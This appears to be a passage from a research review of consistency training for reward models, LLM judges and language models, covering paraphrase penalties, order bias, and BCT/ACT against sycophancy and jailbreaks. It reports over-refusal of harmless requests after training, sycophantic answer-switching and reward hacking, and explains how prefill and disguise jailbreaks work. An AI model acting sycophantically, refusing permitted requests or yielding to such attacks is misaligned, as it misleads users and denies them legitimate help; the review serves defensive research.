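The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 rewording transformations. Some transformations left the rankings mostly intact but still changed the scores a great deal, which matters in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues did not target the transformations at any particular reward model, and they expect attacks tailored to one model to do more damage.

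### Training with a paraphrase penalty

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that could already follow instructions. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with human scores. Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response y, and training minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human score. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but this worked less well in early trials.

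Paraphrases add text to the training set, and more text might help without any penalty. The control experiment therefore gave each paraphrase the human score of its original and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

This control contains a mild consistency penalty of its own. If m is the mean of the two scores and δ their difference, the control's loss equals

2(m − s)² + δ²/2

so it gives the squared disagreement a weight of 0.5, where the explicit penalty gives it 10. For the earlier example of an answer that scored 0.80 in one wording and 0.50 in another, the disagreement adds 0.045 to the control's loss and 0.90 to the penalised loss. A difference between the two methods therefore can't come from the extra text alone, but it could come simply from weighting consistency 20 times as heavily.

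Accuracy before and after rewording was as follows, in per cent, with the drop in brackets:

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 (9.2) | 79.8 → 72.6 (7.2) | 78.9 → 73.1 (5.8) |
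| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

The penalty gave the smallest drop in accuracy after rewording in every category, and roughly halved the drop in both chat categories. A drop can shrink because accuracy rises on the reworded pairs or because it falls on the original ones. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the reworded pairs and fell by 4.2 on the original ones, so more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Chat and Reasoning, most of the reduction came from higher accuracy on the reworded pairs. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the ordinary one both before and after rewording.

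Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed to help on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no examples designed for safety. They acknowledge that it has none for code or mathematics either, yet accuracy on reworded reasoning pairs still rose. They regard accuracy on the reworded pairs as the better guide to quality in practice, since a reward model can do well on the originals by learning patterns specific to the benchmark. The answer formats in mathematics support this view. The drop on Chat Hard is more worrying, because the penalty may also have made the model less sensitive to small differences that matter, and the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

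The training used only paraphrases, yet it helped more on other changes in every category except Safety. With paraphrases excluded, the drop fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat, from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard, from 9.1 to 5.8 on Safety and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. On paraphrases alone, it fell from 5.0 to 1.4 on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but hardly moved on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The penalty seems to have weakened a general reliance on surface features without making the model much better at recognising paraphrases in Chat Hard and Reasoning. This explanation fits the figures for those two categories better than Wu and colleagues' description of the result as robustness to paraphrasing that generalises. A heavier penalty also reduced the drop when the better response appeared above the prompt, a change that has little in common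 with a paraphrase.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses that a language model wrote to each of about 3,000 prompts. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model on responses selected this way and sampled one response per prompt. Llama-3-70B compared the results and chose those obtained with the penalised reward model more often in every setting, up to 59% of the time.

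This is evidence that the penalty helps with selection, but the judge, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the training paraphrases. The penalty trained the reward model to be insensitive to the changes Llama-3-70B makes when it paraphrases, and Llama-3-70B's judgments may be insensitive to the same changes. Wu and colleagues checked that a preference for longer responses didn't explain the result, and they note that human evaluation might reveal more.

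### Small changes that ought to matter

A reward model could be perfectly stable under rewording because its scores barely depend on the text. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checks for this fault with a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two prompts that look alike but need different answers, and a good answer to each. In one item, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for and the second asks what ROM stands for. In another, one prompt asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model and the other asks for those in the additive model.

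The items come from four datasets, on question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues automatically selected pairs of prompts whose similarity an embedding model scored between 0.75 and 0.9. Prompts in pairs above 0.9 might mean the same thing, and those in pairs below 0.75 would be too easy to tell apart.

The test asks two things of a reward model:

- Given one prompt, does its own answer score higher than the answer to the other prompt?
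- Given one answer, does it score higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt?

Reward models based on the 2023 language model LLaMA-7B were right 53.6% of the time on the first question and 49.4% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The same reward models reached 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the four datasets. Three of the researchers answered 100 items, and their majority votes were right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time on the two questions.

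The result on the second question isn't very surprising, because Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt and so doesn't fix how scores for different prompts relate. This doesn't explain the poor result on the first question. A likely reason for that result is that each answer in an item is a good answer to some prompt. A reward model can rank ordinary pairs quite well by general marks of quality, such as fluency and confidence, but these don't help it match an answer to its prompt.

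Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that rely on invariance. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training example with synonyms swapped in, keeps one that lies at the edge of the group in embedding space, and trains on it in place of the original. After training, RewardFusion replaces a response's score with a weighted average over that response and training examples whose similarity to it is above 0.95. Together they raised the two results to 57.3% and 54.1%. Smoothing over synonyms therefore slightly increased sensitivity to meaning here, but the reward models remained far below the human level.

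A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on contrast pairs. Shen and colleagues did this with examples from the question-answering dataset, then used the reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. On 500 questions, human raters preferred this chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and that of a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model 31.1% of the time. They found 52% of its answers acceptable, compared with 44% for the other chatbot. Its usefulness score was also higher, at 57.8% compared with 50.9%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed.

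These downstream gains come from training on contrast pairs, and the experiment didn't include ConvexDA or RewardFusion. Neither approach noticeably changed accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so a developer looking only at that accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either one. Contrast pairs also supply information that a paraphrase penalty lacks, because they mark small changes that should change the score.

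### Consistency from one word to the next

Another group of methods compares a response with its own unfinished versions rather than with a complete rewording. A reward model built on a language model produces a number after every token, based only on the text up to that point. Ordinary training uses only the last number, and the others are mostly noise.

#### Linking scores through the probability of the next token

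Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, interpret the score of an unfinished response as the probability that it will turn out well. Let P be the probability that the generator, the language model writing the response, chooses a particular next token. Then

score before the token = P · (score after it) + (1 − P) · (average score after any other token)

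Since these scores lie between 0 and 1, the scores before and after a token can differ by at most 1 − P, where P is the token's probability. An expected token with a probability of 0.95 can change the score by at most 0.05, while a surprising one with a probability of 0.10 can change it by up to 0.90.

Zhou and colleagues use a loss that labels every unfinished version of a preferred response 1 and every unfinished version of a rejected response 0. Each label's weight is the next token's probability multiplied by the degree to which the neighbouring score already supports the label. In a preferred response, a neighbouring score of 0.8 and a next-token probability of 0.9 give a weight of 0.72. With a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.08. The loss therefore pushes neighbouring scores towards the same label, most strongly where the text is predictable. Zhou and colleagues reject the more obvious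 penalty, a squared difference between neighbouring scores, because the scores are arbitrary at the start of training and making them agree would achieve little.

Zhou and colleagues added this loss to an existing reward model, GRM, which already regularises the network's internal activations. With a small Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.2%, still below chance. The baseline is uncertain, because the published figure for GRM was 69.5%, and they got 73.0% when they reran it. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the gain from the new loss.

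The effect on policies was small. Zhou and colleagues trained two policies with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, using a different reward model to select the pairs for each. On about 500 prompts, an automatic judge preferred the new policy 50.6% of the time and the old one 47.3% of the time. This difference of about 17 prompts could easily be due to chance.

Selection among mathematical solutions gave a clearer result. The accuracy of the solutions that each reward model picked from N attempts by Llama-3-8B was:

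| Reward model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.2% | 45.0% |
| with intra-trajectory consistency | 45.8% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 50.0% |

With GRM, the chosen solutions got worse when the number of attempts (N) rose from 8 to 16, a likely sign of over-optimisation. The decline was much smaller with the new loss. For solutions by another model, Mistral, the decline appeared only with the new loss, and the two reward models were about equal at N = 16.

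The theory explains only part of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the next-token probabilities from the weights lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 75.8% to 75.2%, while removing the neighbouring scores instead lowered it to 73.5%.

#### Scores as forecasts of the final score

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives the intermediate scores an exact meaning. In temporally coherent reward modelling, the score after k tokens should equal the average final score of all the ways in which the response might continue. If r_k is the score after k tokens and r_K the final one, training adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

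lookahead loss = sum over k of (r_k − r_K)²

adjacent-token loss = sum over k of (r_{k−1} − r_k)²

The program treats the final score r_K as a constant in the lookahead loss and the later score r_k as a constant in the adjacent-token loss, so each loss adjusts only the earlier score.

A lemma shows why the lookahead loss produces a forecast. Take one unfinished response and let Z be its final score, which varies with the continuation. For any intermediate score f,

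average of (Z − f)² = variance of Z + (average of Z − f)²

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the loss is smallest when f equals the average of Z. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". With probability 0.7, the response continues with "Canberra" and ends with a score of 2, and with probability 0.3, it continues with "Sydney" and ends with a score of −1. The best intermediate score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1.

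A second lemma shows that the adjacent-token loss gives the same forecast. Working backwards from the end, the score before the last token becomes the average of the possible final scores, the score before that becomes the average of those averages, and so on. For this to work, the later score in each pair has to stay fixed. If both scores could move, each would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, and the scores would lag behind new information.

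The adjacent-token loss therefore imposes a weaker constraint than ordinary smoothness. In the example, the score rises by 0.9 at "Canberra" and falls by 2.1 at "Sydney". These are large jumps for a single word, but their probability-weighted average is zero. The method removes jumps the model could have predicted and keeps those that reflect new information.

Reinforcement learning trains critics with the same two kinds of loss, one that moves each prediction toward the final outcome and one that moves it toward the next prediction. A reward model trained this way can therefore also serve as a critic.

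Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of a public set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. He measured accuracy on full responses and on their first halves:

| Starting model | Ordinary: full | Ordinary: half | Temporally coherent: full | Temporally coherent: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
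| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The extra losses made the intermediate scores informative while barely worsening the final ones, though their effect varied considerably between models. In a response that listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

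The drop in accuracy on full responses stays small only with small weights, 0.01 for the lookahead loss and 0.1 for the adjacent-token loss. When Nikulkov used the lookahead loss alone on the Llama model, accuracy on full responses was 92.7% at a weight of 0.01, 88.3% at 0.1 and 72.8% at 1. The adjacent-token loss reduced accuracy less, to 91.9% at a weight of 1 and 87.3% at 10. Too much weight also made the forecasts less accurate. With the lookahead loss, accuracy on half responses rose from 53% to about 80% as the weight increased to 0.03, then fell to 67% at 0.1.

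Nikulkov says he holds the final score fixed because accuracy on full responses falls faster if that score is also free to move. His tables for the lookahead loss show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 88.3% with the final score fixed and 90.8% with it free. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8% with the score fixed and 83.8% with it free. Either his reason for fixing the score doesn't hold in this experiment or the table captions are swapped.

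The intermediate scores are also only approximate forecasts of the final score. If they were exact, the remaining change in score would be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation instead, which means that a response with a high score partway through tends to end even higher, and that the intermediate scores are not extreme enough.

Locating errors in mathematical reasoning is a harder test of the scores. ProcessBench asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution and reports an F1 score that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. A temporally coherent model trained on mathematics averaged 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method that also learned only from whether final answers were right. Of seven models trained with labels for each step, four scored lower than the temporally coherent model and three scored higher, the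 best reaching 78.3. Temporally coherent training on general preference pairs reached only 23.7, so the training data affected the result more than the choice between the two methods.

For reinforcement learning, the measured benefit is efficiency. Using a single frozen model as both reward model and critic reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A version with a lightly trainable critic saved memory but no time. In a separate comparison using that version, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the new policy's responses in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 34.3%. With the frozen model, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was also 26% lower, for a similar score from a separate reward model. Staying closer to the starting point may leave less room for reward hacking, but the experiments don't test for hacking directly.

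### Judges that depend on the order of the answers

Gemini 3 Pro changed its verdict in another 22.8% of those comparisons when Nikulkov swapped the order of the two responses. Order is unusually well suited to a consistency penalty because swapping two answers leaves their content unchanged, so no one has to check whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. This inconsistency matters for training as well as evaluation, since many developers now use language models as reward models that read two responses, write a critique and name the better one.

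*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts. For each pair of responses, the judge gives eight verdicts, each counted as +1 or −1 depending on which response it favours. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds of training, and uses the sign of the sum as the training label. If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.3, so the label is +1, as the earlier labels favoured. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1 and the others receive −1. Critiques that most resemble the judge's other critiques receive a further 0.1 if their verdict matches the label.

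On five benchmarks, this method raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%, and a simple majority vote without the memory of earlier rounds reached 71.7%. The memory seems to keep the method stable. When Liang and colleagues removed it but kept the reward for similar critiques, accuracy fell to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained judge's 70.9%.

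Liang and colleagues used human labels to filter the training set, removing every example on which the judge matched the human label in all eight attempts. They did not use the labels to grade answers, but their description of the method as free of human annotation is not quite accurate.

To measure dependence on order, they counted a judge as right only if it chose the better response in both orders. With a 4-billion-parameter judge the results were:

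| Training | RewardBench, one order | RewardBench, both orders | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.6% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| with human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |

The stricter count lowered the untrained judge's score on RewardBench by 8.9 points and the self-consistent judge's by 6.1. The smaller drop is an indirect effect of the training, which compares repeated verdicts on the same order and does not reward agreement across orders.

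Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train directly on different orders of the same question in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It ordinarily treats two orders of the same question as unrelated prompts.

If a judge always picks the first response, all its verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. When the average reward is taken within each order, every verdict earns exactly the average, so the judge learns nothing. Zheng and colleagues average over both orders instead. The right verdicts then score above the average and the wrong ones below it, so training starts to discourage always picking the first response. For questions with four options, they use five of the 24 possible orders, chosen so that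 every option appears in every position.

They also add a consistency reward, which for a judge is +λ if the verdicts in the two orders favour the same response and −λ if they don't. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a pair of verdicts then earns:

- 2 + 2λ if both are right
- −2λ if one is right and one is wrong
- −2 + 2λ if both are wrong

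If λ is above 0.5, a judge that is wrong in both orders receives more reward than one that is right in only one. Two correct verdicts still receive the most reward at any λ, because correctness is also rewarded, but a large λ could hinder learning in a judge that is right in only one order. The gated bonus of Zou and colleagues avoids this problem by rewarding agreement only when both verdicts are correct.

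Zheng and colleagues tested three language models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks, with the options in every possible order. They report that the method substantially reduced dependence on order and labels while keeping accuracy high. Their measure of consistent accuracy requires the model to be correct in both orders for pairs. For questions with four options, it requires only that the most frequent choice across the 24 orders be correct, so a model can pass while changing its answer in many of them.

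## Experiments on language models trained to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training applies the paired penalty to a language model's answers. A developer adds a cue that shouldn't change the answer to a prompt, and trains the model to respond as it does without the cue. The idea comes from consistency regularisation, which trains a classifier to give the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) traces its approach to this method and to image models trained to produce similar internal activations for a picture and a rotated copy.

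### Training on the model's own clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this idea on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Irpan and colleagues illustrate the method, known as BCT, with simple arithmetic:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, "What is 2+2?", and save its response, "4".
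2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a maths expert usually answers 5.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

If p is the clean prompt, p̃ the prompt with the cue and y the saved response, step 3 minimises

−sum over t of log π(y_t | p̃, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where y_t is the response's t-th token. Averaged over the responses the original model π₀ might have given, this loss equals KL(π₀(·|p) ‖ π(·|p̃)) plus a constant. BCT is therefore a paired penalty with the clean side frozen and KL as the output distance. For the chatbot that gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 on the plain question and 0.40 after the user suggests Sydney, the KL is about 0.70 if those are the only two answers. It reaches zero when the second probability is also 0.95.

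Chua and colleagues built a test suite with nine kinds of bias and seven question-answering tasks. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, summarises the biases as misleading patterns in worked examples, rationalisation after the fact, and sycophancy. Models switched to the answer the cue implied, and their written reasoning didn't mention the cue. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2022-era chatbot model, against one bias reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks outside the training set. It also reduced biased reasoning by an average of 37% on the other eight biases, so the model learned something more general than to ignore one phrase, but most of the effect was specific to the bias it was trained against.

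Although BCT doesn't need correct answers, it needs a prompt without the cue. Chua and colleagues point out that such a prompt can't be written for some biases. If a model favours the first option in a list, for example, the developer can't write the same question with its options in no order. Zheng and colleagues' method avoids this problem by comparing different orders with each other, without treating any of them as free of the cue.

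### Holding the activations fixed

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal state on the two prompts instead of its responses. The internal state they use is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. If h_{t,l} is this list at token t after layer l, the loss is

average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(p̃) − h⁰_{t,l}(p)‖²

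where h⁰ comes from the original weights and stays constant.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. While the model read the prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt, a technique called activation patching. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Overwriting only a single layer gave 65%.

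The remaining 14% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. The model answers about 39% of the clean questions wrongly. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 13% of its answers would match the user's suggestion by chance. Patching therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the cue's influence. Training with ACT had a much smaller effect, after which the same model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time.

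One reason may be that ACT doesn't cover the whole prompt. Training on every token position made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues applied the loss only to the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", that stretch is "What is 2+2?" A token in these models can draw information only from earlier tokens, so the remark before the question influences the question's activations, and the loss can act on that influence. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may contain only the marker that closes every prompt, which leaves ACT few activations to train on. Irpan and colleagues say ACT still reduced the effect of such cues.

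### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues ran their main experiments on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its extended reasoning turned off. For the training prompts, they added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with and without such a preference.

They compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. DPO trained the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the altered prompt. The "stale data" method was ordinary fine-tuning on responses that Chua and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, with accuracy on the unaltered questions in brackets, both as percentages.

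| Model | No training | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.8 (52.8) | 72.0 (60.9) | 64.0 (58.6) | 61.7 (61.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 70.3 (77.3) | 71.9 (77.2) | 82.4 (77.7) | 80.0 (78.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 64.0 (65.3) | 66.1 (65.3) | 73.3 (66.5) | 74.0 (66.0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 73.0 (79.7) | 72.5 (82.9) | 80.1 (83.3) | 79.5 (82.3) |
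| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 81.4 (66.4) | 73.0 (89.6) | 86.7 (87.8) | 89.2 (89.1) |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both raised resistance by roughly 10 to 15 points, usually without lowering accuracy. On Gemini, which was already the most resistant, BCT raised resistance by 3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2, while ACT raised resistance by less than 1 point and lowered accuracy by 2.5. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

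The test closely resembles the training, since both use multiple-choice questions with a stated preference. It gives less information about sycophancy in open conversation, where users may express an opinion over several messages and a question may have no single correct answer.

### Results on refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that a model answers instead of refusing. Irpan and colleagues treated the disguise as the cue and the plain request as the clean prompt. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

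They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, and helpfulness on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
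| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks in ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 2% before training. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this increase to how they chose among training runs, and report that other settings reduced unnecessary refusals but also made the model somewhat less safe. The filter is probably another cause, because every training example that passes it has a refusal as its target. The model can therefore lower the loss by refusing more often in general, with no penalty for refusing harmless requests. Developers normally add examples of harmless requests with helpful answers, which Irpan and colleagues left out to compare the methods in isolation.

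The measured losses in helpfulness are imprecise because the two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. An automatic judge, itself a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response as a refusal or not but didn't assess its quality. On a sample of deliberately difficult cases, the researchers agreed with its classifications 91% of the time for harmful requests and 79% for harmless ones.

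ACT's effect depended on the model. It cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B and left helpfulness intact, but only from 88.8% to 72.4% on Gemma 3 4B. Combining ACT with BCT on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

The two methods also changed the network differently. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B and found that BCT pushed the activations on the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer without processing the two prompts in the same way.

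### The argument about stale data

Irpan and colleagues also argue for consistency training on practical grounds. Developers often reuse a fixed set of prompts and model answers from one generation of models to the next, and such a set can go out of date in two ways:

- Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, but the saved answers still follow the old rules.
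- Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so that training on them makes the new model worse.

BCT avoids both by regenerating the answers with the current model. If the developer changes the rules and trains the model to follow them on plain prompts, BCT extends the new behaviour to the altered prompts. But the model still needs separate training on the plain prompts, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that BCT can make a model consistently unsafe. Later experiments examine this danger directly, using deliberately flawed models.

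The sycophancy experiment shows the clearest sign of capability staleness: Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers. In the refusal experiment, the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back, and the model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the one trained with BCT. Its MMLU accuracy was 0.5 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash was not outdated enough to do harm. They leave open whether the damage comes from a weaker model's mistakes or from a mismatch in style. This matters to developers because a style mismatch could occur even with data from an equally capable model.

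They expect BCT to be easier to use in production than ACT because it needs no access to activations. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash come from research experiments and are not evidence that Google used either method in the released model.

### Other internal quantities

Each transformer layer combines attention with an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a consistency training method for each part.

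MLP consistency training compares the MLP's internal activations on the clean and altered prompts. The loss is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors, so it ignores their size. The MLP's weights are frozen during training, so the loss can fall only if attention changes the MLP's inputs.

Attention consistency training compares the model's attention weights on the two prompts. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights on the two prompts, averaged over heads, tokens and layers. Gautam and colleagues chose this measure from seven candidates because it is bounded and gave the smoothest training.

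They tested both methods, along with ACT and BCT, on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is how often a model picks the suggested answer when the prompt contains the cue, minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. The first two columns below give this rate as a share of its value before training. The third gives how often the model agrees with the user on a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy.

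| Quantity held fixed | Held-out biases | Suggested answers on MMLU | Agreement on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| output tokens (BCT) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| residual stream (ACT) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| MLP activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |
| attention weights | 0.019 | 0.085 | 84% |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer in multiple-choice questions. They helped much less on Anthropic's test, which includes political and philosophical opinions. BCT has the lowest average agreement on that test, mainly because of one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%. Agreement fell by at most five points on the other four models.

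These results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT and ACT about equally good against sycophancy. The training differed in several ways. Irpan and colleagues updated the original weights of the attention layers and searched for the best learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small add-on matrices. BCT may need larger changes to the model than Gautam and colleagues' training made, but neither group tested this.

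The new methods were less reliable against jailbreaks. Attention consistency training cut attack success on ClearHarm from 49% to 24% for Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything. BCT and MLP consistency training had little effect on average. ACT's results are unclear because Gautam and colleagues list it as untested on jailbreaks in one table but give it the same three figures as BCT in another.

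#### Failures that the internal methods miss

In a prefill attack, someone supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that it continues complying. These words come after the prompt, so the prompt's tokens can't attend to them. Activations and attention weights over the prompt are therefore identical with and without the attack, and a loss that compares them is zero from the start.

BCT can be applied to the response itself. Gautam and colleagues used a version that moves the model's next-token probabilities, at every point in the supplied text, towards the ones it would have at the start of its own answer. On 50 test cases, the extra compliance caused by the attack fell from 52% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 0% for Gemma 3 27B. With so few cases, the true rate could still be several per cent. The training also included a small loss on ready-made refusals, which may account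 for some of the effect.

In a second test, Gemma 3 27B's answers were rejected 20 times in a row without explanation. By the last turn, an automatic judge rated 62% of its responses to open-ended requests as highly distressed in tone. BCT, with calm answers to the original request as targets, reduced this to 0%. The three internal methods raised it to 85–90%. Gautam and colleagues explain that the distress builds up over the whole conversation, most of which has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the internal losses have no suitable target.

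BCT also stopped a model from taking on a person's persona after reading biographical facts about them. Before training, the model adopted the persona in more than 90% of trials. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it adopted none of 44 personas. Twenty of these were harmless figures, such as Einstein and Shakespeare, whom a user might want the model to portray. The model had learned to ignore biographical context in general, which may be more invariance than a developer wants.

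Training against one problem sometimes affected others. BCT on jailbreaks lowered the biased reasoning rate on sycophancy questions by 58%, but MLP consistency training on sycophancy worsened responses to repeated rejection. It is impossible to tell whether BCT on repeated rejection made responses to harmful requests better or worse, because Gautam and colleagues report a figure that rose from 0.49 to 0.87 but call it the attack success rate in one place and the refusal rate in another.

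#### Which quantity to hold fixed

Gautam and colleagues recommend internal methods when a cue surrounds an otherwise unchanged question, and BCT when the problem lies in the response as a whole. The results of Irpan and colleagues only partly support this recommendation. Jailbreaks surround an unchanged request with a cue, yet BCT stopped far more of them than ACT did on Gemini and both Gemma 3 models.

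The best layers for applying the loss also differed between experiments. MLP consistency training worked best when it covered every layer, and attention consistency training when it covered only the last quarter. Irpan and colleagues found that ACT did worse when they trained only the second half of the network's layers. The choice of distance measure can matter more than the choice of layers. In MLP consistency training on Gemma 3 4B, replacing cosine distance with squared distance raised the biased reasoning rate from 0.07 to 0.16, while restricting the loss to the last quarter of the layers raised it to 0.11.

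An analysis of Gemma 3 4B suggests why the three internal methods gave similar results on sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues measured the average change that each method made to the model's activations on 300 questions. The changes from the internal methods pointed in nearly the same direction, while BCT's pointed in a different one. Blocking the change in the residual stream at a middle layer removed almost all of the effect of all four methods. Whether a method uses internal activations or output therefore seems to matter more than which internal quantity it uses, at least for this model and this kind of cue.

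### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT trains the model only on its own responses to the clean prompt. In use, the model may write a first sentence that leans towards the cue, and BCT's training data has no examples of how to continue from there. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, try to fix this by training on what the model currently writes when the cue is present.

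The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. At each step:

1. The model in training writes a response y to the prompt with the cue, p̃.
2. The teacher reads the clean prompt p and computes the probability it would have given to each token of y.
3. An update lowers the average of log π(y_t | p̃, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) − log π₀(y_t | p, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

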